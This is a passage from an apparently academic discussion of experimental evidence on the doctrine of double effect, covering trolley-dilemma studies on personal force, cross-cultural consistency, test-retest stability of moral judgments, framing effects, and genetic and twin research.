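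### Verdicts without reasons

Few of the people who judged the cases differently could explain why. Hauser and colleagues accepted any explanation that identified a real difference between the stories, even one unrelated to double effect. They excluded blank answers and those that added facts, such as that men walking on a railway are reckless. They accepted 30 per cent of the 330 remaining explanations for the switch and footbridge cases. Of the 68 people who judged the two loop cases differently, only 23 gave a usable explanation, and the researchers accepted three of those.

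Cushman and colleagues found that this difficulty was greater for some distinctions than for others. When people had judged a harmful action worse than a harmful omission, 81 per cent of their explanations were adequate, compared with 60 per cent for physical contact and 32 per cent for means and side effects. When asked to justify their answers to a means and side-effect pair, people said in 22 per cent of cases that they were unsure how to, and in 17 per cent that they now saw no moral difference.

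Mikhail would expect people to use a rule they can't state, and Cushman and colleagues likewise concluded that the distinction works through intuition. But people may also fail to name a principle because they never used it and were reacting to something else in the story. The 17 per cent who took back their answers are a difficulty for the grammatical view. Withdrawing an answer on a second look is a sign that it was a mistake, and the pattern these people withdrew was the one that double effect predicts.

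### Muscle and intention

One candidate for this other factor is personal force, a term from *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009). An agent uses personal force when his own muscles supply the force that hits the victim, as when he pushes someone with his hands or a pole. Firing a gun or opening a trapdoor doesn't count, because an explosion or gravity supplies the force.

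Greene and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions of the footbridge case. The agent pushed the man with his hands, pushed him with a pole, opened a trapdoor with a switch beside him, or opened it with a switch far away. People rated the two trapdoor versions alike and the pole much like the hands, so neither distance nor touch made a detectable difference. But they rated using the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch. The man's death is a means of saving the five in all four versions, so double effect can't explain why people objected more to the pole than to the switch.

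Another experiment varied both force and intention. It used the two loop cases, where the agent only throws a switch, and two new stories in which a man stands on a narrow footbridge between the agent and the switch. In one, the agent runs for the switch and knocks the man off as a side effect. In the other, he has to push the man out of his way. People rated the deliberate push lower than the other three acts, which they rated about the same. This suggests that force and intention each had little effect alone, and that people disliked the combination.

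The deliberate push is a debatable example of harm as a means. The agent needs the man out of the way but doesn't need him hurt, so the agent could say, as the potholers could, that the death wasn't part of the plan. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Greene and colleagues found no difference between the loop and the blocked loop, and attributed the earlier result to wording. In the loop case that Hauser and colleagues used, readers learned of a heavy object on the side track and then read that "The heavy object is 1 man". In the blocked loop, the man stood in front of the object. If people recoiled from a story that described a man as an object, some or all of the 16-point gap was a framing effect. But the failure to find a gap is weaker evidence than it seems. With 152 people for the loop and 74 for the blocked loop, the study had, by a standard calculation, about a one in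 three chance of missing a difference as large as the original.

They reanalysed the ratings that Cushman and colleagues collected in 2006, and the results support double effect more. They sorted 19 of the stories by whether the harm was a means and whether the agent used personal force. The table gives the average rating on the seven-point scale.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Gap |
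|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

Personal force more than doubled the gap, but a gap remained without it. The wording of the loop story can't explain that remaining gap, because most of these stories didn't involve loops.

These results bear on whether to trust the intuition, because philosophers who defend double effect often appeal to how plausible its verdicts seem. If much of that plausibility comes from cases in which the agent also uses muscular force, they need a reason to trust the part of the reaction that responds to intention while discarding the part that responds to force. They would have to discard the latter because few would want to argue that killing a man by pushing him is morally worse than killing him with a trapdoor.

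### What remains when there is no contact

In *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, Adam Feltz and Joshua May (2017) pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They analysed the studies in three batches because results from different designs are hard to combine. In studies where each person rated only one kind of case, people rated harm as a side effect 0.87 standard deviations more acceptable than harm as a means. The gap was 0.99 when the means case also involved personal contact and 0.41 when it did not. In studies where each person rated both kinds, the gap was 0.71 with personal contact and 0.24 without it.

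For yes-or-no answers without contact, the odds of approving the harm were 2.18 times as high when it was a side effect as when it was a means. In the loop case, 56 per cent permitted the turn, which gives odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 2.18 gives odds of 2.77, or about 74 per cent, close to the 72 per cent that Hauser and colleagues found for the blocked loop. With contact, Feltz and May report an odds ratio of 19.48, but this is probably a misprint because it lies outside their own confidence interval of about 4.5 to 11.6.

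Individual studies of the two loops disagree. Mikhail found that 62 per cent permitted the turn in the blocked loop and 48 per cent in the loop case. Two later studies found no gap. In one, 89 per cent approved in both cases, and in the other, 77 per cent did. Feltz and May think that most studies that missed the effect were too small to detect it. They found no sign that researchers had inflated the average by leaving disappointing results unpublished. Even so, the intervals around the no-contact estimates are wide. The one around 0.41 runs from almost zero (0.02) to 0.80.

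Feltz and May doubt that the small remaining effect is just a performance error, as a sceptic who thinks people have no such principle could claim, because it turns up even where nobody gets hurt. In one case they describe, spilled bleach is running towards five rare books. Many people think it more acceptable to divert the bleach, knowing that it will ruin one other book, than to block it with somebody's book. A defender of double effect could say, they note, that contact merely helps people notice that a harm is a means, much as opening your eyes helps you notice that an apple is red without making it red. That is possible, but defenders have usually presented the distinction as obvious, not as one that people overlook unless somebody gets pushed.

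The remaining possibility is that people react to a combination of features. We may have evolved to be alarmed by typical violence, in which one person deliberately and physically harms another, or we may respond to how involved the agent is in causing the harm. The combined view best fits the large effect of contact. It fits the books less well, although Feltz and May had too few non-violent studies to test this properly.

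Cushman and Young (2011) argue instead that the distinction between means and side effects shapes how people understand an action before they judge it morally, and that the moral judgment follows from that understanding. People tend to see a harm as more intentional when it is a means than when it is a side effect. If they also think intentional harm is worse, they will judge the loop more harshly than the blocked loop without needing a rule about means. They would use the same understanding of action in nonmoral cases, such as working out whether a gardener meant to flood the path or only to water the roses.

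On this account, people could share the pattern without sharing a specifically moral faculty, because they need only an ordinary grasp of what other people are trying to do. This would also help explain why they struggle to state the principle. In Mikhail's theory, the reader also infers the agent's plan, so the two accounts overlap on much of the process. They differ on whether the mind then applies a separate moral rule like double effect. Both accounts predict a difference in ratings between two stories, so finding one can't settle that question.

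Feltz and May reject another possible explanation for the small gap, that people see the death in both loop cases as intended. The idea draws on experiments which found that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. If it were right, approval should be low in both cases, but the studies that found no gap found high approval in both.

### The same order in 42 countries

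If double effect belongs to a moral faculty that everyone has, the pattern of judgments should not depend on where people live. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people in ten languages. They were collected through Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the classic trolley cases. Each person saw the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order and chose what the man in the picture should do.

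In all 42 countries, people approved of the sacrifice most often in the switch case (81 per cent, averaged across countries), less often in the loop (72 per cent) and least often on the footbridge (51 per cent). *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project to repeat published experiments, had included the same cases. According to Awad and colleagues' summary of its results for 19 countries, approval was higher for the switch than for the loop in 17, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The other two countries had small samples and differences that could easily be due to chance.

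The level of approval varied much more across countries than the order did. People in the United States were far more willing to sacrifice the one than people in China or Japan, but Asian countries also differed widely from one another. Approval tended to be higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, which psychologists call high relational mobility. The correlation across countries was 0.67 for the switch and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse sacrifice look less trustworthy, and that this hurts them more where friends are hard to replace. People there might keep an unpopular view to themselves or never come to hold it.

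Approval levels also depend on who answers and how the researcher asks. Awad and colleagues found 51 per cent approval of the push, compared with 11 per cent on the Harvard website, and they estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. They also cite evidence that approval in footbridge-like cases has risen in recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Neither the 51 per cent nor the 11 per cent is a reliable estimate of the share of humanity that would permit the push.

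The gap between switch and loop was fairly uniform in the countries with the largest samples, while the gap between loop and footbridge varied. This might mean that reactions to using someone as a means are much the same everywhere and that culture affects reactions to shoving. The first inference is uncertain because the loop also has a different track and a more complicated story than the ordinary switch, and the study had no blocked loop to rule those differences out.

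In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested force and intention more directly by repeating Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries. They collected answers from 27,502 people but excluded 80.6 per cent of them from the main analysis, mostly for already knowing such dilemmas or failing an attention check. Participants in all three groups of countries rated the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force. In the trolley version, ratings on a nine-point scale fell by 0.85 points in the Eastern group, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western.

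The evidence that force matters more when the harm is intended was less consistent across the groups. Bago and colleagues assessed it with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. They counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was about 150 billion in the Western group, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. When they added back participants who already knew the dilemmas, the Southern factor rose to about 3 million, but the Eastern one rose only to 2.9. A factor near 1 leaves the question open, and the main analysis of the trolley cases had only 323 Eastern participants, compared with 2,971 Western ones.

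People within each country can disagree widely even if every country ranks the cases in the same order on average. With 81 per cent approving of the switch and 51 per cent of the push, between 30 and 49 per cent of people in the average country must have approved of the switch alone. So more than half of those who answered did not combine permitting the switch with forbidding the push, which is the contrast that double effect was supposed to explain. Someone who believes in a shared faculty can reply that these people do feel the difference, but too weakly to change a yes into a no. Testing that reply would take ratings of both cases from the same people on more than one occasion, because in a single set of answers a weak aversion to using someone as a means can look the same as a passing mood.

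## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Retesting people after a week can help distinguish a lasting aversion, which should still be there, from a passing mood, which will probably be gone. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave the same people six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. They recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, and analysed the answers of the 288 who took part both times and passed an attention check.

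### Six dilemmas, a week apart

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the stories in full. They include the footbridge case and the surgeon who could kill one patient for his organs. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant can press a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. A man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth. A hostage can save himself and four others by cutting another hostage's throat. A mother is hiding from soldiers with her baby and four neighbours, and they will all be killed unless she smothers the baby to stop its crying.

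People rated each act from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between the two weeks so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Hostage | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
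| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Fourteen per cent crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other, and about another 11 per cent moved onto or off the midpoint. The smallest possible reversal is two points, from 3 to 5 or back. The average reversal was 3.56 points, comparable to a move from 2 to 5 or 6, which is more than a slight shift around the midpoint.

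People reversed their answers twice as often on the gas story as on the footbridge. Of the six stories, the gas story is the closest to the switch case. We would expect this pattern from the invented sum for Ruth and Tom, where Tom's leaning was close to zero in the switch case but far below zero in the footbridge case.

The transplant story had the fewest changes and yet one of the lowest correlations, probably because almost everyone thought that the surgeon should not kill the patient. When most ratings sit at one end of the scale, people differ little from one another, and a few large changes can sharply lower the correlation. The lower correlation for the surgeon than for the baby is therefore not evidence that people were less sure about the surgeon.

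The reversals were spread across many people. Of the 288, 46 per cent reversed on none of the six dilemmas, 33 per cent on one, 16 per cent on two and about 5 per cent on three or four. If everyone had the same chance of reversing on a given dilemma, as given in the table, about 41 per cent would have reversed on none. The actual figure is only a little higher, so some people are slightly more changeable than others, but mostly different people reversed on different dilemmas.

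Of the ratings that changed in the second week but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, only 45 per cent moved further from it. Greater confidence should have moved them all that way, so people did not just grow more confident either.

### One answer and an average of five

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had already reported a test-retest correlation of 0.66. Their 122 adults answered yes or no to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat their own 0.66 as a replication, but the two figures measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the two ratings of each dilemma and then averaged the six correlations, whereas Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers before correlating them. Averaging answers cancels some of the noise, so a correlation of 0.66 between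 averages implies a lower correlation between single answers.

An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that answers to any two different dilemmas correlate at 0.2, whether people give them in the same week or a week apart. If the test-retest correlation for one dilemma is *r*, the correlation for an average of five is

(*r* + 4 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2)

With *r* = 0.66, this gives 0.81. For the average to correlate at only 0.66, *r* would have to be about 0.39. The yes-or-no format could account for part of the difference, because a person who is close to undecided can only change his answer by reversing it, while on a seven-point scale he could move one point.

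Helzer and colleagues also asked samples of 130 and 327 people for 32 judgments each, in eight contexts that tend to raise or lower utilitarian answers. People's rankings from least to most utilitarian stayed largely the same across contexts, and consistency was nearly perfect once the researchers added up the judgments. A trait theorist would expect that from so many answers. People could still waver a good deal on single dilemmas, and a context could still move everyone's verdict in the same direction.

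### Noise or second thoughts?

Reversals would not be a concern if people had good reasons for them, such as a better argument or a point they had missed. To find out whether they did, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third week, and 241 people gave usable answers.

In a simple model where reversals are only noise, each person has a fixed leaning on each dilemma, for or against, and any single answer departs from it with probability *e*, independently of the other weeks. A reversal happens when exactly one of two answers departs from the leaning, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.14 gives an *e* of about 0.08, so roughly one answer in twelve or thirteen would depart from the person's leaning.

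Now suppose Tom reversed between the first two weeks. His first and second answers are equally likely to have been the departure from his usual leaning. If it was the first, he is now back at his usual leaning and will reverse again with probability *e*. If it was the second, he will return to his usual leaning with probability 1 − *e*, so his overall chance of reversing again is one half. Someone who did not reverse the first time has a chance of *e*(1 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)), or about 8 per cent, of reversing the next time. If reversals are pure noise, then, half of those who reversed will reverse back and about 8 per cent of the others will reverse, an odds ratio of about 11. If the reversals were lasting changes of mind, almost nobody would reverse back and the odds ratio would be close to zero.

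Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people who had reversed their answer were more likely to reverse it again, with an odds ratio of 4.94. Rehren's thesis gives 7.61 for the same 241 people. Overall, 14 per cent reversed the first time and 12 per cent the second. At those rates, an odds ratio of 4.94 would mean that about 32 per cent of earlier reversers reversed again, compared with 9 per cent of everyone else. An odds ratio of 7.61 would mean about 39 and 8 per cent. Both sets of percentages are far closer to what we would expect from noise than from lasting changes of mind.

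This comparison is loose, however, because the model allows only two answers, while the real scale had seven points. Someone who went from 2 to 6 and then to the midpoint, 4, did not count as reversing back, so the real rate should be somewhat below one half even if every change was noise. The researchers also estimated their odds ratios with a mixed-effects model, which allows some people and some dilemmas to be more changeable than others. These odds ratios are not simple comparisons of two percentages, so the conversion above is only approximate.

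Rehren's thesis tests whether changes in people's ratings last by comparing the size and direction of each change with the next. If each rating is a fixed leaning plus random noise, a person whose rating rises by two points one week should on average fall by one point the next, a slope of −0.5. If changes last, the slope should be about zero. Rehren found a slope of −0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.43 to −0.34. If the changes were a mixture of noise and lasting shifts that do not depend on one another, noise would account for about 78 per cent (0.39/0.5) of the variation in how ratings changed, and lasting shifts for the other 22 per cent.

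People's own reports also suggest that few of the changes came from reflection. Almost half (46.5 per cent) had thought about the stories or discussed them outside the study, but only 16.2 per cent of all participants said that doing so had changed their mind about any of them. They accounted for 16.7 per cent of the changed ratings between the first two weeks and 18.8 per cent of the reversals, so they were hardly more changeable than people who reported no change of mind. Some of them had not changed a single rating. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse. People who liked mental effort reversed slightly more often, and those better at resisting tempting wrong answers slightly less often. This evidence is not conclusive, because people often don't know why their judgments change, and the scale for mental effort was poor.

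Among the 241 people who took part in all three weeks, the average correlation rose from 0.67 between the first two weeks to 0.74 between the last two. This fits the noise model badly, because constant noise would have left the correlation the same. By the third week, people may have remembered their answers or begun to form a view on stories that had been new to them.

We also can't tell from the noise model who is producing the noise. Its predictions of one half and 8 per cent stay the same if *e* varies from person to person, as long as reversals average 14 per cent. Everyone might have a definite leaning on the gas story and misreport it 8 per cent of the time. Or 72 per cent of people might never waver on a typical dilemma while the other 28 per cent have no leaning and choose at random each time, which would also produce reversals in 14 per cent of cases. Mikhail could accept the first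 possibility as slips in performance. The second is closer to what Slovic meant by constructed preferences, though only for a minority on any given story. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask the same question many more times, as some have since done with choices about who should receive a kidney.

### Are dilemmas unusually unstable?

Sacrificial dilemmas set two serious moral concerns against each other, so Rehren expected people to waver on them more than on ordinary moral statements. For comparison, he used earlier studies of two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures the concerns in Haidt and Graham's theory. One of its statements is that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and bravery.

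Answers to the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to the foundations and cooperation questionnaires. Test-retest correlations for the foundations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 among students who answered about five weeks apart, and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another group after a month. For the cooperation questionnaire they ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. Rehren also reanalysed public data from 127 people who had answered the foundations questionnaire three times. Depending on the foundation, 13 to 20 per cent of their answers to its moral statements reversed between the first and second times, and 10 to 15 per cent between the second and third, similar to the 14 and 12 per cent for the dilemmas.

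But the intervals in that study were two and a half years and one year, while those for the dilemmas were about a week. If people reverse as often on dilemmas after a week as they do on general statements after two and a half years, the dilemmas may well be less stable. That depends on what causes the reversals, because a careless or moody answer is as likely after a week as after two years, whereas real changes of outlook accumulate. Rehren's slope for the questionnaire was −0.32, a little further from the −0.5 expected from pure noise than the slope for the dilemmas, which is consistent with people having had more time to change their views. A fair comparison would ask the same people both kinds of question, on the same scale and over the same interval.

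### When the wording changes

These reversals happened even though only the characters' names changed in the wording, so they provide a baseline for research on framing. Suppose a researcher shows people two wordings of one dilemma a week apart and 20 per cent reverse their answers. About 14 per cent might have reversed even if they had read the same wording twice, so the change in wording may have affected far fewer than 20 per cent of people.

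Most framing studies avoid this problem by giving each wording to a different group, but, as with the two loop cases, the gap between the groups doesn't show how many individuals would judge the two versions differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), where they had the same people judge both versions for four types of framing. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments, a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's 2008 argument that no moral intuition is justified without support.

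The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argues that framing effects are too modest to support that conclusion. A statistically significant difference between groups shows that the wording affects some people, but the reliability of an intuition depends on how often the wording changes people's verdicts. If approval falls from 70 to 55 per cent with a change of wording, as many as 85 people in 100 may give the same verdict either way. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that 15 is the fewest people the wording could have swayed, and that people can't tell which group they are in. Even so, his argument is much stronger if the chance of being swayed is one in two than if it is about one in seven.

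*Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports that 1,040 people's choices in a trolley dilemma did not differ significantly between two wordings. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size, and confirmed that the effect was very small. This result is hard to reconcile with the wording effect that Petrinovich and colleagues found and Sinnott-Armstrong relied on.

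Changing the task may affect people's answers more than changing the wording. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with a total of 719 people and found that people can reverse their judgment of which of two sacrifices is morally worse depending on how they are asked, such as whether they judge the two together or separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found the same kind of reversal with bets. In both cases, a reversal is better evidence that people construct their judgments when asked than a small shift on a rating scale would be. But a reversal only concerns how people rank two acts, and acts that seem about equally bad can switch ranks without much change in how bad either seems.

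#### Dilemmas in a foreign language

The language of the story should not matter morally either. Yet several experiments found that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reports that an earlier pooled analysis put the difference at 0.52 standard deviations for the footbridge and 0.11 for the switch, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A foreign language may dull the emotional reaction to the shove, or it may make moral rules come to mind less easily.

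Nadarevic and colleagues published their predictions, then tested for the effect in German speakers who read dilemmas in German or English. Neither of their two experiments reproduced it. They concluded that if the effect exists, it must be very small or depend heavily on circumstances. The first experiment is weak evidence about the footbridge dilemma alone, because the researchers had wanted 80 people to detect even a medium-sized effect on a single dilemma, and only 64 remained after exclusions.

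People reading in a foreign language may also understand the stories less well and answer more at random. This could explain why other researchers found that they responded less to both moral rules and consequences. Random answers move any percentage towards 50. Suppose that 20 per cent of people lean towards approving of the shove. If 5 per cent of all answers go against people's leanings, 23 per cent will approve, but if 20 per cent do, 32 per cent will. The foreign-language readers would then seem more utilitarian even if their values were the same. However, random answering would also make them seem less willing to throw the switch, because most people approve of that, and the pooled results show them slightly more willing. Random answering may therefore explain part of the effect on the footbridge, but probably not all of it.

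#### Raising and lowering the number saved

Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly asked 179 people about the footbridge case, first raising and then lowering the number of lives the push would save, or the reverse. Most people's judgments stayed consistent. The other 44 people (24.6 per cent) either changed their answer at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their answer depended on the order of the questions that came before.

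Of the two patterns, only hysteresis is a kind of instability. In the invented example, Tom's aversion to the push was 6.9 and his concern was 1 per life, so he would refuse to save a net six lives but agree to save a net seven. He would switch at the same point whether the numbers were rising or falling, and a looser version of double effect allows for such a threshold. With hysteresis, he might refuse until the push saved ten lives, then keep approving as the numbers fell until it saved only five. His answer at seven lives would depend on which numbers he had read before. Faiciuc's 24.6 per cent combines the two patterns, so at most that share of people showed hysteresis, and fewer did if any of them had a fixed threshold. The steady answers of the rest are not conclusive evidence of stability, because someone who has just answered a nearly identical question may repeat the answer to look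 consistent.

### Is it only measurement error?

Someone who thinks moral values are stable can accept all these figures and blame the questionnaire. People answer questions about strange stories on a screen for a dollar, skim some of the details and take the task less seriously than a real emergency. On this view, Tom's judgment stayed the same, and the study measured it badly.

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then judged them again. In the first round, 62 per cent of the pairs received two different ratings. Even a one-point difference counted, and the average gap was only about one point. In the second round, people narrowed 63 per cent of these gaps and closed 46 per cent completely.

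The average inconsistency score, which could range from 0 to 25, fell from 5.11 to 3.68 among people who judged the cases again one at a time, and from 5.10 to 2.98 among people who saw each pair side by side. Chance would have narrowed some gaps, because a pair whose ratings happened to be far apart the first time will usually be closer the next, but it would have widened as many as it narrowed, so it doesn't explain the overall fall. Some of the first answers were therefore careless by the person's own standards, and people corrected them on a second look. Yet 30 per cent of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent as before, and some people recognised an inconsistency and left it in place.

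The reply is less convincing as an explanation of reversals. Measurement error is the difference between an answer and the true value behind it, so calling Tom's reversal an error assumes that he had a settled judgment to misreport. If everyone has a settled judgment and 8 per cent of answers misreport it, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to below 2 per cent. But if 28 per cent of people have no leaning on the case, the majority of their three answers will be as arbitrary as any one of them. The three weeks of data fit both possibilities equally well.

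Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that even ordinary measurement error can be too large for some purposes. Psychologists have sometimes used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and about one person in seven would get a different label a week later. The error matters much less when researchers average many dilemmas, as Helzer and colleagues did, or only want to know what share of a population approves. But it is a serious problem for a philosopher who rests a principle on her own verdict about one case. She may be steadier than the people in these studies, though experiments have found that the order of the cases affects philosophers' judgments too.

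However, people can't all be answering at random. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier played a version in which their choice decided which other participants would get paid. Their old answers predicted their new choices, and the result was statistically significant. The link may be small, but there must be some lasting difference between people for any link to persist across four years and a change from imaginary deaths to real money.

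## What genetic studies show about the differences

Genes may partly explain differences in moral judgment that last for years. Some researchers have compared the judgments of people who carry different versions of one gene. Others have compared identical twins with fraternal twins, which can show roughly how much genes contribute to the differences overall, but not which genes are involved.

### The serotonin transporter

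*Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Marsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2011) examined a gene that affects serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The gene holds the instructions for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gap between cells. The gene has a long version and a short version, and the short one produces less of the transporter. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a person can have two long copies (LL), one of each (SL) or two short ones (SS). Earlier studies had linked the short version to stronger emotional reactions to unpleasant things, so Marsh and colleagues expected its carriers to be more reluctant to harm an innocent person, even as a side effect.

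Sixty-five healthy adults rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 (least) to 7 (most). Each story came in matched versions with the same physical act, so personal force can't explain a difference in ratings between them. In one pair, you push over a tree to save five people from a rolling boulder. In the side-effect version, the tree diverts the boulder onto somebody else. In the means version, somebody is sitting in the tree and falls into the boulder's path.

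When the harm was a side effect, the average rating was 4.98 among the 22 LL people, 4.65 among the 30 SL people and 4.29 among the 13 SS people. The three groups gave similar ratings when the harm was intended.

If Marsh and colleagues' result is right, the size of the double effect gap depends partly on a person's genes. In the invented sum for Ruth and Tom, both had the same extra aversion of 3 to harming someone as a means. The result suggests that this extra aversion varies from person to person, because people with two short copies objected more to harm as a side effect but no more to harm as a means. They would be less guided by double effect than other people, though not because they cared less about the victim. Mikhail could accept this variation, as long as everyone draws the distinction to some degree.

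But 13 people is a very small group. The LL and SS groups differed by 0.69 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 1.4. The response times also fitted the theory. LL people took longer the less acceptable they judged a side-effect harm, as if rejecting it went against their first reaction, while the other groups showed no such pattern. But these times came from the same 65 people, so they are not independent support.

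Marsh and colleagues linked their finding to a drug experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010). Volunteers who took citalopram, an antidepressant that blocks the serotonin transporter, became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. The short version of the gene yields less of the transporter, so both it and citalopram should slow the removal of serotonin, and both were associated with more reluctance to harm. But citalopram affected judgments about personal, intended harm, such as pushing someone off the footbridge, whereas the gene seemed to matter only for harm caused as a side effect. Bernhard, Chaponis and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in the oxytocin receptor gene (OXTR)*, call the genetic pattern surprising because intended personal harm provokes the strongest emotional reaction. Marsh and colleagues themselves warn against comparing a drug that changes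 serotonin briefly with a gene that a person has had since conception. The gene's main effect may be on how a growing child responds to stress.

The drug experiment is the better evidence of cause, because the experimenters decided who got the drug. It also shows that a pill can shift people's answers without changing their genes, so even if serotonin explains part of the difference between Ruth and Tom, that part need not be permanent.

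### A search through 49 variants

Bernhard and colleagues criticized the serotonin study because it was very small, had no second sample, and left unclear whether the researchers had tested other variants without reporting them. They also objected that it ignored ancestry. Suppose a sample includes people from two countries, and people from one are more likely to carry the short version and, for purely cultural reasons, less willing to sacrifice anyone. The gene would then predict people's answers even if it had no effect on those answers.

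Bernhard and colleagues analysed only people of European ancestry and adjusted for the remaining differences in descent. They asked 228 people for yes-or-no answers to 12 dilemmas like the footbridge and tested 49 variants in ten genes. Two variants passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, one in the gene for the oxytocin receptor and one in a gene for a vasopressin receptor. (Oxytocin and vasopressin are related hormones that affect social behaviour.) But on average, one in twenty variants with no effect passes this threshold, so about two of the 49 would be expected to pass by chance (49 × 0.05 = 2.45). Neither variant remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

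For this reason, the researchers tested those two variants again in 322 new people, who rated the same 12 dilemmas and five realistic medical ones. The vasopressin result did not replicate, and neither did any of the links between the two variants and personality found the first time, such as one with neuroticism. The oxytocin result replicated at almost the same size. The more copies of the rarer version people had, the less utilitarian their answers were on both the original and the medical dilemmas.

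This is much better evidence than the serotonin study offers. If neither variant had any effect, a result this strong, in the same direction as before, would turn up for one of them less than once in a hundred attempts. But an effect this large is hard to believe. The correlation of about 0.15 means that the variant accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in people's ratings (0.15² = 0.0225). In studies of hundreds of thousands of people, single common variants usually account for well under a tenth of one per cent of the differences in a behavioural trait. The effect may be real but smaller than this correlation suggests.

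Palumbo, Mariotti and colleagues tested three other variants of the oxytocin receptor gene in 129 male insurance brokers and 109 other men. No single variant affected answers to moral dilemmas, but a profile that combined variants did. Three variants with three possible genotypes each can combine in 27 ways, so a combination could easily appear to have an effect by chance. The combined result is therefore weak evidence until another study replicates it.

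### Why single-gene findings rarely last

Suppose a genetic variant accounts for 0.1 per cent of the differences in people's answers to dilemmas. A study of 65 people would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect, compared with 5 per cent for a variant that does nothing. In a study that small, a variant reaches significance only if it appears to account for at least about 6 per cent of the differences, so any significant result would exaggerate the true effect at least about sixtyfold. Nearly a quarter of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. Researchers would need almost 8,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

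Small samples are most misleading when researchers can also choose among many genes, many outcomes and several ways of grouping people. Some combination will usually reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish that result than the ones that didn't. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) showed how serious this problem was in research on depression, which researchers had often linked to the short version of the serotonin transporter gene. They tested 18 well-known candidate genes, including that one, in samples of tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The candidates predicted depression no better than other genes did. Border and colleagues didn't study moral judgment, but Marsh and colleagues' explanation depends on a similar link between the short version and negative emotion.

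Bernhard and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody had replicated the serotonin finding. A direct replication would give the same kind of matched stories to a new and much larger group and compare the same genotypes. *The Multifaceted Effects of Serotonin Transporter Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR)* (Martínez, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined the same variant, but studied anxiety, implicit moral attitudes and harmful behaviour rather than whether the variant changes the double effect gap. For now, the claim that this gene influences double effect depends on 65 people, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

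### What twins can show

Twin studies can estimate genetic influence without identifying individual genes. Identical twins share virtually all their genetic variants, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants on which people differ. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in their moral judgments than fraternal twins, their greater genetic similarity may be the reason.

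Suppose that researchers ask many pairs of twins about a dilemma, and that ratings correlate at 0.50 between identical twins and at 0.28 between fraternal twins. In the simplest model, the resemblance between twins comes from genes and from the environment they share:

identical twins: genes + shared environment = 0.50

fraternal twins: ½ × genes + shared environment = 0.28

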